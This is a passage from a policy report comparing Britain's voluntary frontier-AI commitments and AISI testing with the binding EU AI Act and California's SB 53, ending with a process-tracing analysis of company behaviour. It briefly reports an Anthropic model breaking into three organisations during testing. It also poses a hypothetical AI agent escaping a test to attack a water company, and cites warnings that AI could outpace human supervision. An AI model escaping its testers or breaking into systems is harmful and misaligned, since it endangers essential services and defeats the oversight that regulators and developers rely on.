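The government had announced its own proposals on 12 October, the day before the hearing. Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, that the government could not leave it to developers alone to judge and control the dangers of their technology. He promised to use frontier AI to strengthen the government's cyber defences and to set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. He also said he would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, could better protect essential services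 from AI.

That bill tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers. It requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Ministers said they would also look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She noted that even incident reporting was only under consideration and might apply only to victims. If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test and broke into a water company's network, the water company would have to report the attack within a day. The October proposals do not clearly oblige the developer to report the escape, although the developer would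 probably know first and could warn the agent's other targets.

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons' specialist committees. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a cyber-attack that he believed AI tools had enabled. He read out parts of a letter in which AISI warned that, if development continued on its current course, AI might improve faster than people could learn to supervise it, though AISI said this remained highly uncertain, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

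Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it. At home, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

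Two of the guardrails, on incident reports and independent checks, address gaps that the Commons committee had identified. Burnham only asked companies to be transparent, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. His government will pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the amendment it promised on 30 November only commits it to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. That would at most put a duty on departments, not developers.

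The government does not appear to have replied formally to *Guardrails for growth* by early December. Burnham's statement suggests that it has chosen to put the international agreement first, which the committee warned against. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which supported the Finnish call for mandatory tests.

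## The same companies under binding rules in the EU and California

The European Union and California passed AI laws while British ministers were putting one off. Both laws apply to the four companies with London offices (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta), and both cover many of the same subjects as the Seoul commitments. If legal force affects how these companies behave, we would expect them to have done things for European or Californian officials that they did not do for British ones.

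### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Every developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material.

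Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The leading models of all four companies almost certainly exceed this threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross it, though the developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The British government considered a reporting duty based on model size in 2023 but never proposed one.

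The remaining duties are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and its infrastructure from cyber-attacks.

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, so Google could in principle face a fine of more than $10 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to let it evaluate a model, whereas AISI has no right to evaluate models.

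*Article 93* also allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If, during talks, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. British officials have no such power over the promises companies made in Seoul.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Companies can choose how to show that they comply. The simplest way is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that signatories face less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect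 less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The Code's safety chapter is much more specific than the Act. A signatory writes a framework for managing risks. Before it puts a model on the market, it sends the AI Office a report on the model, its risks and its safeguards, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation. Qualified outsiders must generally test the model too (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). The signatory reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

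Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code, though Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on 18 July 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Kroet (2025) reported Meta's complaint that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". A year later Meta had still not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), but it must still obey the Act.

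Meta refused to sign the Code fourteen months after signing the Seoul commitments, so it probably expected the Code to be more burdensome. But the Code also covers copyright and documentation, and Meta may have objected mainly to those parts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter.

### The Commission's first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published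 summaries of their training material nor taken part in informal talks.

The Commission did not at first name the recipients, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, identifies two of them as OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned that summer's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's break-ins at three organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. A British official could then only have asked again, while the Commission can fine a company that withholds information or gives a misleading answer. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some other developers received no request because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission.

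It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened while the companies were testing models. Only the EU's courts can settle the question. Four members of the European Parliament argue that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

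So far, enforcement has gone no further than asking questions. Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but by early December it does not appear to have done so or fined any of the four companies under the Act. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, thinks this is nowhere near enough.

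The EU's legal powers have not given it quick access to models either. The New Indian Express reported that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export orders, and that an EU official admitted such a delay could happen again. The UK's AISI had published its results on Mythos Preview in April. The Commission is now building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

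### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a working group, which recommended transparency and incident reporting in June 2025, as the Center for AI Safety recounts. SB 53, the weaker successor to SB 1047, became law on 29 September 2025 (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)) and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. All four companies very probably qualify.

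Each developer must publish a framework that sets out its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards and its internal governance. It must review the framework every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes its risk assessments and the role of outside testers. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that this report can be part of an ordinary model card or system card. Every three months, the developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

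The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings, an American research institute. The developer must specify whether the incident involved internal use of a model, as the text in Counsel Stack shows, so California has dealt more explicitly than the EU with models not yet available outside the company. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that officials can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

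The law also protects employees who report safety violations, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The Commons committee identified weak protection for such employees as one of the gaps in Britain. The EU's AI Office offers a confidential reporting tool for the same purpose (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

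The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework or makes false statements about its risks. Developers' own safety promises have therefore become legally enforceable in California. The fine is trivial for companies of this size, but a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise would probably hurt them more.

### Three outputs under three regimes

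| Output | Regime | Duty | Recipient | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | UK (Seoul commitments) | Publish one by February 2025 | The public | None |
| | EU (Act and Code) | Signatories write one and keep it up to date | AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
| | California | Publish one, review it yearly and publish changes within 30 days | The public | Up to $1 million per violation |
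| Safety report at release | UK (Seoul commitments) | Report on capabilities and limitations, with no deadline | The public | None |
| | EU (Act and Code) | Signatories submit a report before the model goes on the market | AI Office | As above |
| | California | Publish a report before releasing the model | The public | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Incident reporting | UK | No duty on developers | None | None |
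| | EU (Act and Code) | Report serious incidents without undue delay; signatories within 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As above |
| | California | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |

The binding rules differ most from Britain's voluntary approach on incident reporting, because Britain never asked companies for a general commitment to report incidents. The Seoul commitments and the Californian law call for much the same safety framework, but the law adds a penalty for not complying.

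Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model. It could argue that this kept its Seoul commitments, which set no deadline, but SB 53 would have required the report by the day of release. Google might have repeated its defence that the release was experimental, since the law exempts models that outsiders receive mainly to help develop or evaluate them. That defence would have been hard to maintain for a product open to hundreds of millions of people.

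### What the companies changed

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company naming one of these laws as its reason for acting. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework and said that SB 53 required it. That statement is documentary evidence that the law led to the framework's publication, and it is better evidence than any available for the effect of the five principles in the British white paper. But Anthropic also wrote that much of the framework reflected what it had been doing for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law made Anthropic formalise its practices, though there is less sign that it changed them.

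Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. The California law requires a company to publish such a change but leaves the content of the policy largely to the company. The binding law therefore did no better than the Seoul commitments at holding Anthropic to the promise that would have been hardest to keep.

The best evidence that binding rules have influenced Google is still the language of systemic risk in its Gemini 3 Pro report. Unlike Anthropic, Google does not name a law as its reason for publishing the report.

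OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents of summer 2026 before telling the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Commission officials described these briefings as voluntary. The Act already required reports of serious incidents by then, although the Commission could not yet punish a company for failing to make one. The companies may have been complying with that requirement, or they may have wanted a good relationship with a regulator that was days away from receiving its powers. Either motive would be an effect of the law. They may instead have briefed several governments as a courtesy, in which case the Act made little difference.

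The pauses in OpenAI's training that summer are weaker evidence. OpenAI had announced its two-week pause before the Commission sent its first requests, so the requests cannot have caused it. The prospect of enforcement may have contributed, but the company cited the attack on Hugging Face and its own tests.

Meta has published nothing comparable that credits either law with a change. In principle Meta is a useful comparison, because it must obey the Act but has not signed the Code. If the three signatories now prepare more thorough safety reports than Meta does, the Code may be the reason. But companies send these reports to the AI Office in confidence, so only the Commission can make the comparison. European law may be changing companies' behaviour more than outsiders can see. Regnier told reporters that the Act had already forced companies to hand over information, but declined to give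 details.

Binding rules elsewhere can also affect how companies behave in Britain, which makes it an imperfect comparison case. Meta says it does not build separate models for different countries, and the other three sell largely the same models everywhere, so a safeguard that Google adds for the European Commission will usually protect British users too. Companies may also write one safety policy to satisfy everyone. METR (2025) has published a sample framework that follows the EU Code and draws on the common elements of companies' voluntary policies. If a company adopts something similar, it will be hard to tell which government's request led to which part of the policy.

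### Products that reached Britain first

The usual argument against binding rules is that companies withhold products from places that have them. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable. It still planned to release the models, which handle images as well as text, in Britain. Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to British users in March 2023. EU users had to wait until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that Google had not given it enough information.

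These cases suggest that Britain gained something from being outside the EU. But both disputes were about data protection, and both came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied. Britain had kept almost the same data protection law after leaving the EU, and Meta said it faced less uncertainty about how British regulators would apply it. Meta also resumed training on users' posts in Britain first, in September 2024, and in the EU the following spring.

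When OpenAI launched Sora, its video generator, in December 2024, it withheld the product from both Britain and the EU, then released it in both at the end of February 2025. British users got Sora no sooner than EU users, even though Britain had no AI law.

There is little public evidence that the AI Act's own duties have delayed a frontier model. Companies that dislike a law have an interest in blaming it for delays that may have ordinary causes. The US government caused the delay in testing Mythos.

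### British influence on the foreign rules

Some of the rules that now bind these companies abroad resemble promises that Britain helped arrange. If the rules' drafters borrowed from those promises, British policy may have affected the companies through other governments' laws.

The best evidence that the UK influenced the EU's code is that former AISI staff helped write it. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the nine experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter included Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of AISI, and Alexander Zacherl, an early member of its staff. They presumably drew on what they had learned there, though nothing public connects a particular clause to them. The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, also acknowledged "international approaches" among its influences, a phrase that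 could cover the Seoul commitments but also the G7's code of conduct and American policy.

California's statute requires companies to explain how they incorporate international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, according to the digest of the bill at CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. The legislature noted in its findings that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The Seoul deadline had helped make this an industry norm. Legislators probably find it easier to require what most of an industry already does, and companies find it harder to call the requirement impossible.

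Britain did not invent responsible scaling, however. METR and Anthropic had developed it by September 2023, and California could have copied Anthropic's policy directly. European lawmakers also agreed on the Act's main duties on systemic risk, including model testing and incident reporting, in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. Seoul could therefore have influenced European rules mainly through the Code.

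On current evidence, Britain probably contributed modestly to the Code and to SB 53, mostly by helping to make frameworks common enough for others to require. Those requirements have practical force because the Commission and the Californian attorney general can enforce them. Testimony from the drafters and earlier drafts with their sources marked would help to measure Britain's effect.

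## What would explain a weak effect

The seven cases contain many documents, tests and repairs that match what British ministers asked for, but no public evidence that a company stopped or delayed a model's release because of them. At least seven explanations for this are common, but most seem convincing only when applied to a single case. The effect may also be stronger than it appears, because much of what passes between AISI and developers is confidential.

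### Absent, small or hidden

The UK AI Security Institute had tested frontier models for two years before it released its first public analysis of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That private testing could have changed how laboratories behaved without outsiders hearing about it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, where they scored 16 companies on their 2023 promises to the American government. They used only what the companies had published, and acknowledged that a company could be keeping a promise without publishing any evidence of it.

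To settle the matter, researchers would need AISI's findings on a model, the date it sent them, the developer's reply, and the developer's release plans from before and after it received the findings. If British testing has no effect, the plan and the safeguards will not change, except in ways the developer had already scheduled. If the effect is small, engineers will have fixed faults that AISI found, but the release date will not have moved. If there is a hidden constraint, the developer will have delayed the release or cancelled a feature because of AISI's findings. Researchers would need to compare several models, including some that AISI never tested, because developers also find and fix faults themselves.

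Hidden repairs are more likely than hidden delays. A company has good security reasons not to describe a weakness, whereas reporters ask about a missed launch date and ministers would want credit for the delay. But a company can also move a date it never announced. Confidential testing therefore probably conceals some repairs, perhaps many, and could conceal a few delays.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report publicly, for instance six months after making a promise, whether they acted differently because of it. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how they were carrying out their commitments, but not what they had changed as a result.

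### No penalty for breach

Perhaps the most popular explanation is that a company loses nothing by breaking a promise to the British government. *How commerce influences health and oral health* quotes Panjwani and Caraher, who made the general point in a critique of an English public health scheme: "Being government-led counts for little in the absence of sanctions to drive compliance."

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when one company behaves badly. Each company therefore gains from its rivals' good behaviour and has less reason to behave well itself. Careless companies may also join a voluntary scheme to look like the careful ones.

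King and Lenox tested this on American chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

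King and Lenox compared toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities owned by members and non-members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms, which suggests that joining made little difference. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a study of members alone would have made the programme look very successful.

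American nuclear operators did better with a similar scheme, according to research by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox discuss. The operators' association twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties. AISI is well informed but cannot impose penalties. King and Lenox also think that the press and campaigners can partly fill this role, which is consistent with Google naming its outside testers only after months of criticism.

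If penalties matter most, developers should keep the same promise more reliably where breaking it is an offence. This can now be tested in California, where the law requires a safety report by the day of release. If the four companies publish these reports late as often as they did under the Seoul commitments, the lack of a penalty was not the main problem.

### American owners and a small market

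The effect may also be weak because the people who decide on releases answer to an American parent company and, through it, to the American government. A laboratory in this position cannot promise a British minister anything its owner will not support. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, describes DeepMind as a symbol both of Britain's strength in AI and of its failure to compete at the frontier without American patronage. DeepMind said it sold itself to Google partly to get access to computing power, and in 2023 Britain had only 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity.

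Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) argue in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that if Britain demanded something companies did not already do, they might leave the British market, which is smaller than the EU's and much easier to give up.

This explanation fits September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and the American government was reportedly asking for that. But it also implies that companies with other owners should be readier to do what Britain asks, and the Seoul commitments suggest the opposite. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having published no safety framework. Nine of the eleven American signatories published one, compared with only three of the other nine. American ownership therefore seems to matter when the two governments want different things,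 but it does not explain why companies neglect a British request that Washington does not oppose.

### Promises to do what companies already did

A policy will also have little effect if companies promise only what they were doing anyway. The best evidence of this comes from the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which the British government launched in 2011. Food and drinks companies, other employers and charities signed pledges to improve people's health. The then health secretary expected it to achieve more than a law would, faster and at less cost.

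In *Getting England to be more physically active* (2015), Knai, Petticrew and colleagues estimated how much of this was new. They read each organisation's plan and judged whether the pledge had prompted the actions listed, might have prompted them, or had nothing to do with them. If a firm had already been running a cycling scheme for years before 2011, they didn't count it as an effect of the pledge. The researchers relied on the organisations' own accounts, so they probably overestimated the effect.

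Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) brought the results together in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*. The scheme had likely prompted 26 per cent of the actions on food, 15 per cent on physical activity, 11 per cent on alcohol and 7 per cent on health at work. One businessperson told them that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway".

The Seoul commitments do better on a rough version of the same test. Nine of the twenty signatories, or 45 per cent, published their first framework after the summit, so the summit can have prompted at most those nine. Writing a framework is also a smaller step than changing how a company works. Ritchie and colleagues write that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

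On this view, companies should do best on promises to do what they already do. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for the White House promises. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Eleven scored zero for protecting their models' weights from theft, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Some of those zeros could be misleading, because a company may protect its weights well but prefer not to describe how.

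AISI's testing is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not regularly give unreleased models to a British government body until 2024.

### Competition between developers

Knai and colleagues note that businesses will not usually volunteer for anything that puts them at a disadvantage. A developer that holds a model back for another month of tests may lose customers to a rival that does not. King and Lenox say the nuclear scheme succeeded partly because regulation had limited competition among the operators.

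Competition can explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and why Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report was ready. But frontier developers are always competing. Gemini 3 Pro also entered a crowded market, yet Google published its safety results on the day of release. To test this explanation, somebody would first have to measure the competitive pressure on each release, for instance by how recently a rival had launched a better model, and then check whether the releases under the most pressure had the poorest testing. If they didn't, competition would be a weak explanation for the differences between releases.

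### Rules about use

Ritchie and colleagues recount that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Parliament in 2023 that the white paper amounted to "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators". He complained that nobody would regulate the development of AI where no regulator already existed. If he was right, British regulators should affect frontier developers only where an existing law covers what they do. This happened when Meta paused its training on British users' posts, which data protection law covers as personal data.

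The explanation would fail if a regulator had used the five principles to change how a company trained or released a model, but there is no public sign that one has. The explanation also covers only the white paper. The Seoul commitments and AISI's tests concern how models are developed, so their limited effect must have another cause.

### Who shaped the policy, and what it was for

Companies may have helped to write requests that they could easily meet. The Responsibility Deal is again the clearest example. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on its main group and 11 of the 15 on its alcohol network. Six health organisations withdrew before the launch because they thought the deal put business interests first. Knai and colleagues found that the pledges relied more on giving people information than on measures with better evidence, such as restrictions on marketing.

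The AI companies had access to ministers. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Rishi Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one the following month. But the three had come to discuss the risk of human extinction, so their influence may have made the government more worried about AI.

Comparing successive drafts of the government's requests would help test whether companies weakened the policy. If they did, the text should become softer after officials consulted them. The government's October 2023 list of good practice still asked developers to tell the authorities whenever a model crossed a danger threshold. This counts somewhat against the idea, although the list was not binding.

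A different explanation is that ministers wanted investment and information, and never really tried to constrain anyone. Much of the evidence comes from Ritchie and colleagues. The taskforce that became AISI began with the aim of building British capabilities and spreading the use of AI. AISI's mandate was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", which it can do without changing any models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that companies were outspending the British state on innovation and that ministers should approach them with "humility" and "statecraft". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the AI bill may not have appeared partly because ministers feared losing overseas investment.

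If this explanation is right, we would expect ministers to give way whenever a safety request threatens an investment. A single case in which they insisted and the UK lost jobs or data centres as a result would count heavily against it. Labour's manifesto already counts somewhat against it, since a party that wanted only investment had little reason to promise binding rules for these companies.

Both explanations can be true, and either could explain why the promises recorded existing practice. Ministers who want investment may ask for little, and companies that advise them may help keep the demands low.

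### Why "the rules were voluntary" is not enough

A good explanation has to set out the steps by which a cause changes what someone at a company decides. It also has to account for differences between companies and between releases by the same company, and to fit the cases in which conduct did change. It should let us predict what would happen if one condition were different.

"The rules were voluntary" is a poor explanation on all four counts. It describes the policy but not how anyone reached a decision. The rules were equally voluntary for every company, so they cannot by themselves explain why DeepMind was reportedly the only one of the four to have given AISI a model before release by April 2024, or why Google published its safety report late for one Gemini model and on time for the next. OpenAI scored 83 per cent on the White House commitments and Apple 13 per cent, although both had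 signed voluntarily. Companies also met some of Britain's voluntary requests. Nine wrote their first safety frameworks after Seoul, and AISI's red team says that developers try to fix the faults it finds.

A better explanation is that companies meet a voluntary request when it takes little effort, when outsiders can easily see whether they have complied, and when no government more powerful than the UK's objects. The Seoul commitments allow a partial test. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 but set no deadline for reporting on new models. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by March, while Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that month without a safety report. If this explanation is right and the signatories had also promised a report on the day of each release, Google would probably have published at least a short one when it released the model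 on 25 March.

The test is imperfect because the two promises differ in how hard they are to keep as well as in visibility. A few people can write a framework in a few weeks, but a safety report needs finished tests, and waiting for them can hold up a product. To separate the two factors, researchers would need an easy promise without a deadline or a hard one with a deadline.

### Process tracing

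Process tracing is a method for testing a causal claim about a single case. The researcher works out what traces each step of the supposed process should have left and looks for them. For example, if AISI delayed a model's release, AISI must have found a fault and reported it, a person with power over the release must have learned of it, and the release plan must have changed afterwards.

A claim that Britain changed a company's decision can be true only if the British request or finding reached the people in charge before they decided. Meeting this condition adds little support for the claim, because officials send companies many messages that change nothing. DeepMind's safety framework passes this test because it came out after the government's list of good practice. Anthropic's first policy probably fails it, since it came out in the same month as Donelan's request.

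Other traces are close to decisive. One example is an internal release log, written at the time, in which a manager moves the launch by three weeks and gives AISI's report as the reason. Such an entry would be hard to explain if AISI had made no difference. But failing to find one proves little, because such logs are private.

Most evidence is somewhere in between. It helps to compare how likely each piece would be if one explanation were true with how likely it would be if its rival were, because only the ratio of the two matters.

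### Why AISI saw one Gemini and not the other

AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release but had Gemini 3 beforehand, if the parliamentary question of January 2026 was correct. Here are two explanations for the difference:

- *British pressure.* AISI, ministers or parliamentarians complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google restored early access because of it.
- *A planned launch.* Google's normal process for a finished product already included AISI. Gemini 2.5 Pro skipped that step because Google hurried it out as an experiment.

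The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside testers could send prompts to a later preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 05-06, with its safety filters off. The longest continuous access before deployment lasted between three and five weeks. Google had apparently arranged proper outside testing ahead of the finished version, which fits the planned launch somewhat better.

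The percentages below are invented to show the method. Nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Probability if British pressure is the reason | Probability if a planned launch is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers had weeks with a later preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 80% |
| Google named no outside testers in its Gemini 3 safety report, though parliamentarians had asked it to | 30% | 60% |
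| Google promised AISI "priority" access in a memorandum in December 2025 | 60% | 40% |

Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first. The testing of the later preview is half as probable under British pressure as under the other explanation, so the odds of British pressure become 1 to 2. The missing names halve the odds again, to 1 to 4. The memorandum is one and a half times as probable under British pressure, which brings the odds to 3 to 8. The probability of British pressure is then 3 in 11, or about 27 per cent.

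Suppose Google publishes an internal launch checklist from September 2025, with a new line requiring early access for AISI and a note that the technology department had complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Say the chance of such a document is 40 per cent if British pressure was the reason and 2 per cent if it was not. The document would then multiply the odds by 20, raising the probability that British pressure was the reason from 27 to 88 per cent. If the checklist instead dated from February 2025 and already required early access for finished products but exempted experiments, the chances might be 5 per cent if British pressure was the reason and 50 per cent if it was not. The probability would then fall from 27 to about 4 per cent.

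The result also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who started by giving British pressure a 20 per cent chance would put it at 9 per cent after the public evidence and 65 per cent after the September checklist. Both people would think British pressure unlikely after the public evidence and the better explanation after the checklist, but they would still disagree about how likely it was.

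Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given either explanation, which is doubtful when one company produced most of them. The calculation also compares only these two explanations. AISI may not have asked for Gemini 2.5 Pro in time, or may have had no staff free to test it, and both reasons may have played a part in Google's decision.

### The explanations against the seven cases

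In the table, "fits" means that the case went roughly as we would expect from the explanation, "mixed" that parts of it did, and "against" that it mostly did not. A dash means that the case tells us little either way. No explanation fits every case. Two of them explain the most. The lack of penalties explains why companies could ignore what ministers asked for, and the wish for investment and information mainly explains why ministers asked for so little.

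| Explanation | Five principles | Safety policies | AISI's tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro | American request | Promised bill | EU and California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for breach | Fits | Mixed | Mixed | Fits | Fits | Mixed | Mixed |
| American ownership | – | Against | Mixed | – | Fits | Mixed | Mixed |
| Promises matched existing practice | – | Mixed | Against | Against | – | – | Fits |
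| Competition between developers | – | Fits | Mixed | Mixed | – | – | Fits |
| Rules aimed at use | Fits | – | – | – | – | Fits | Mixed |
| Developers' influence on policy | Mixed | Mixed | – | – | – | Mixed | – |
| Policy meant for investment and information | Fits | Mixed | Fits | Fits | Fits | Mixed | – |
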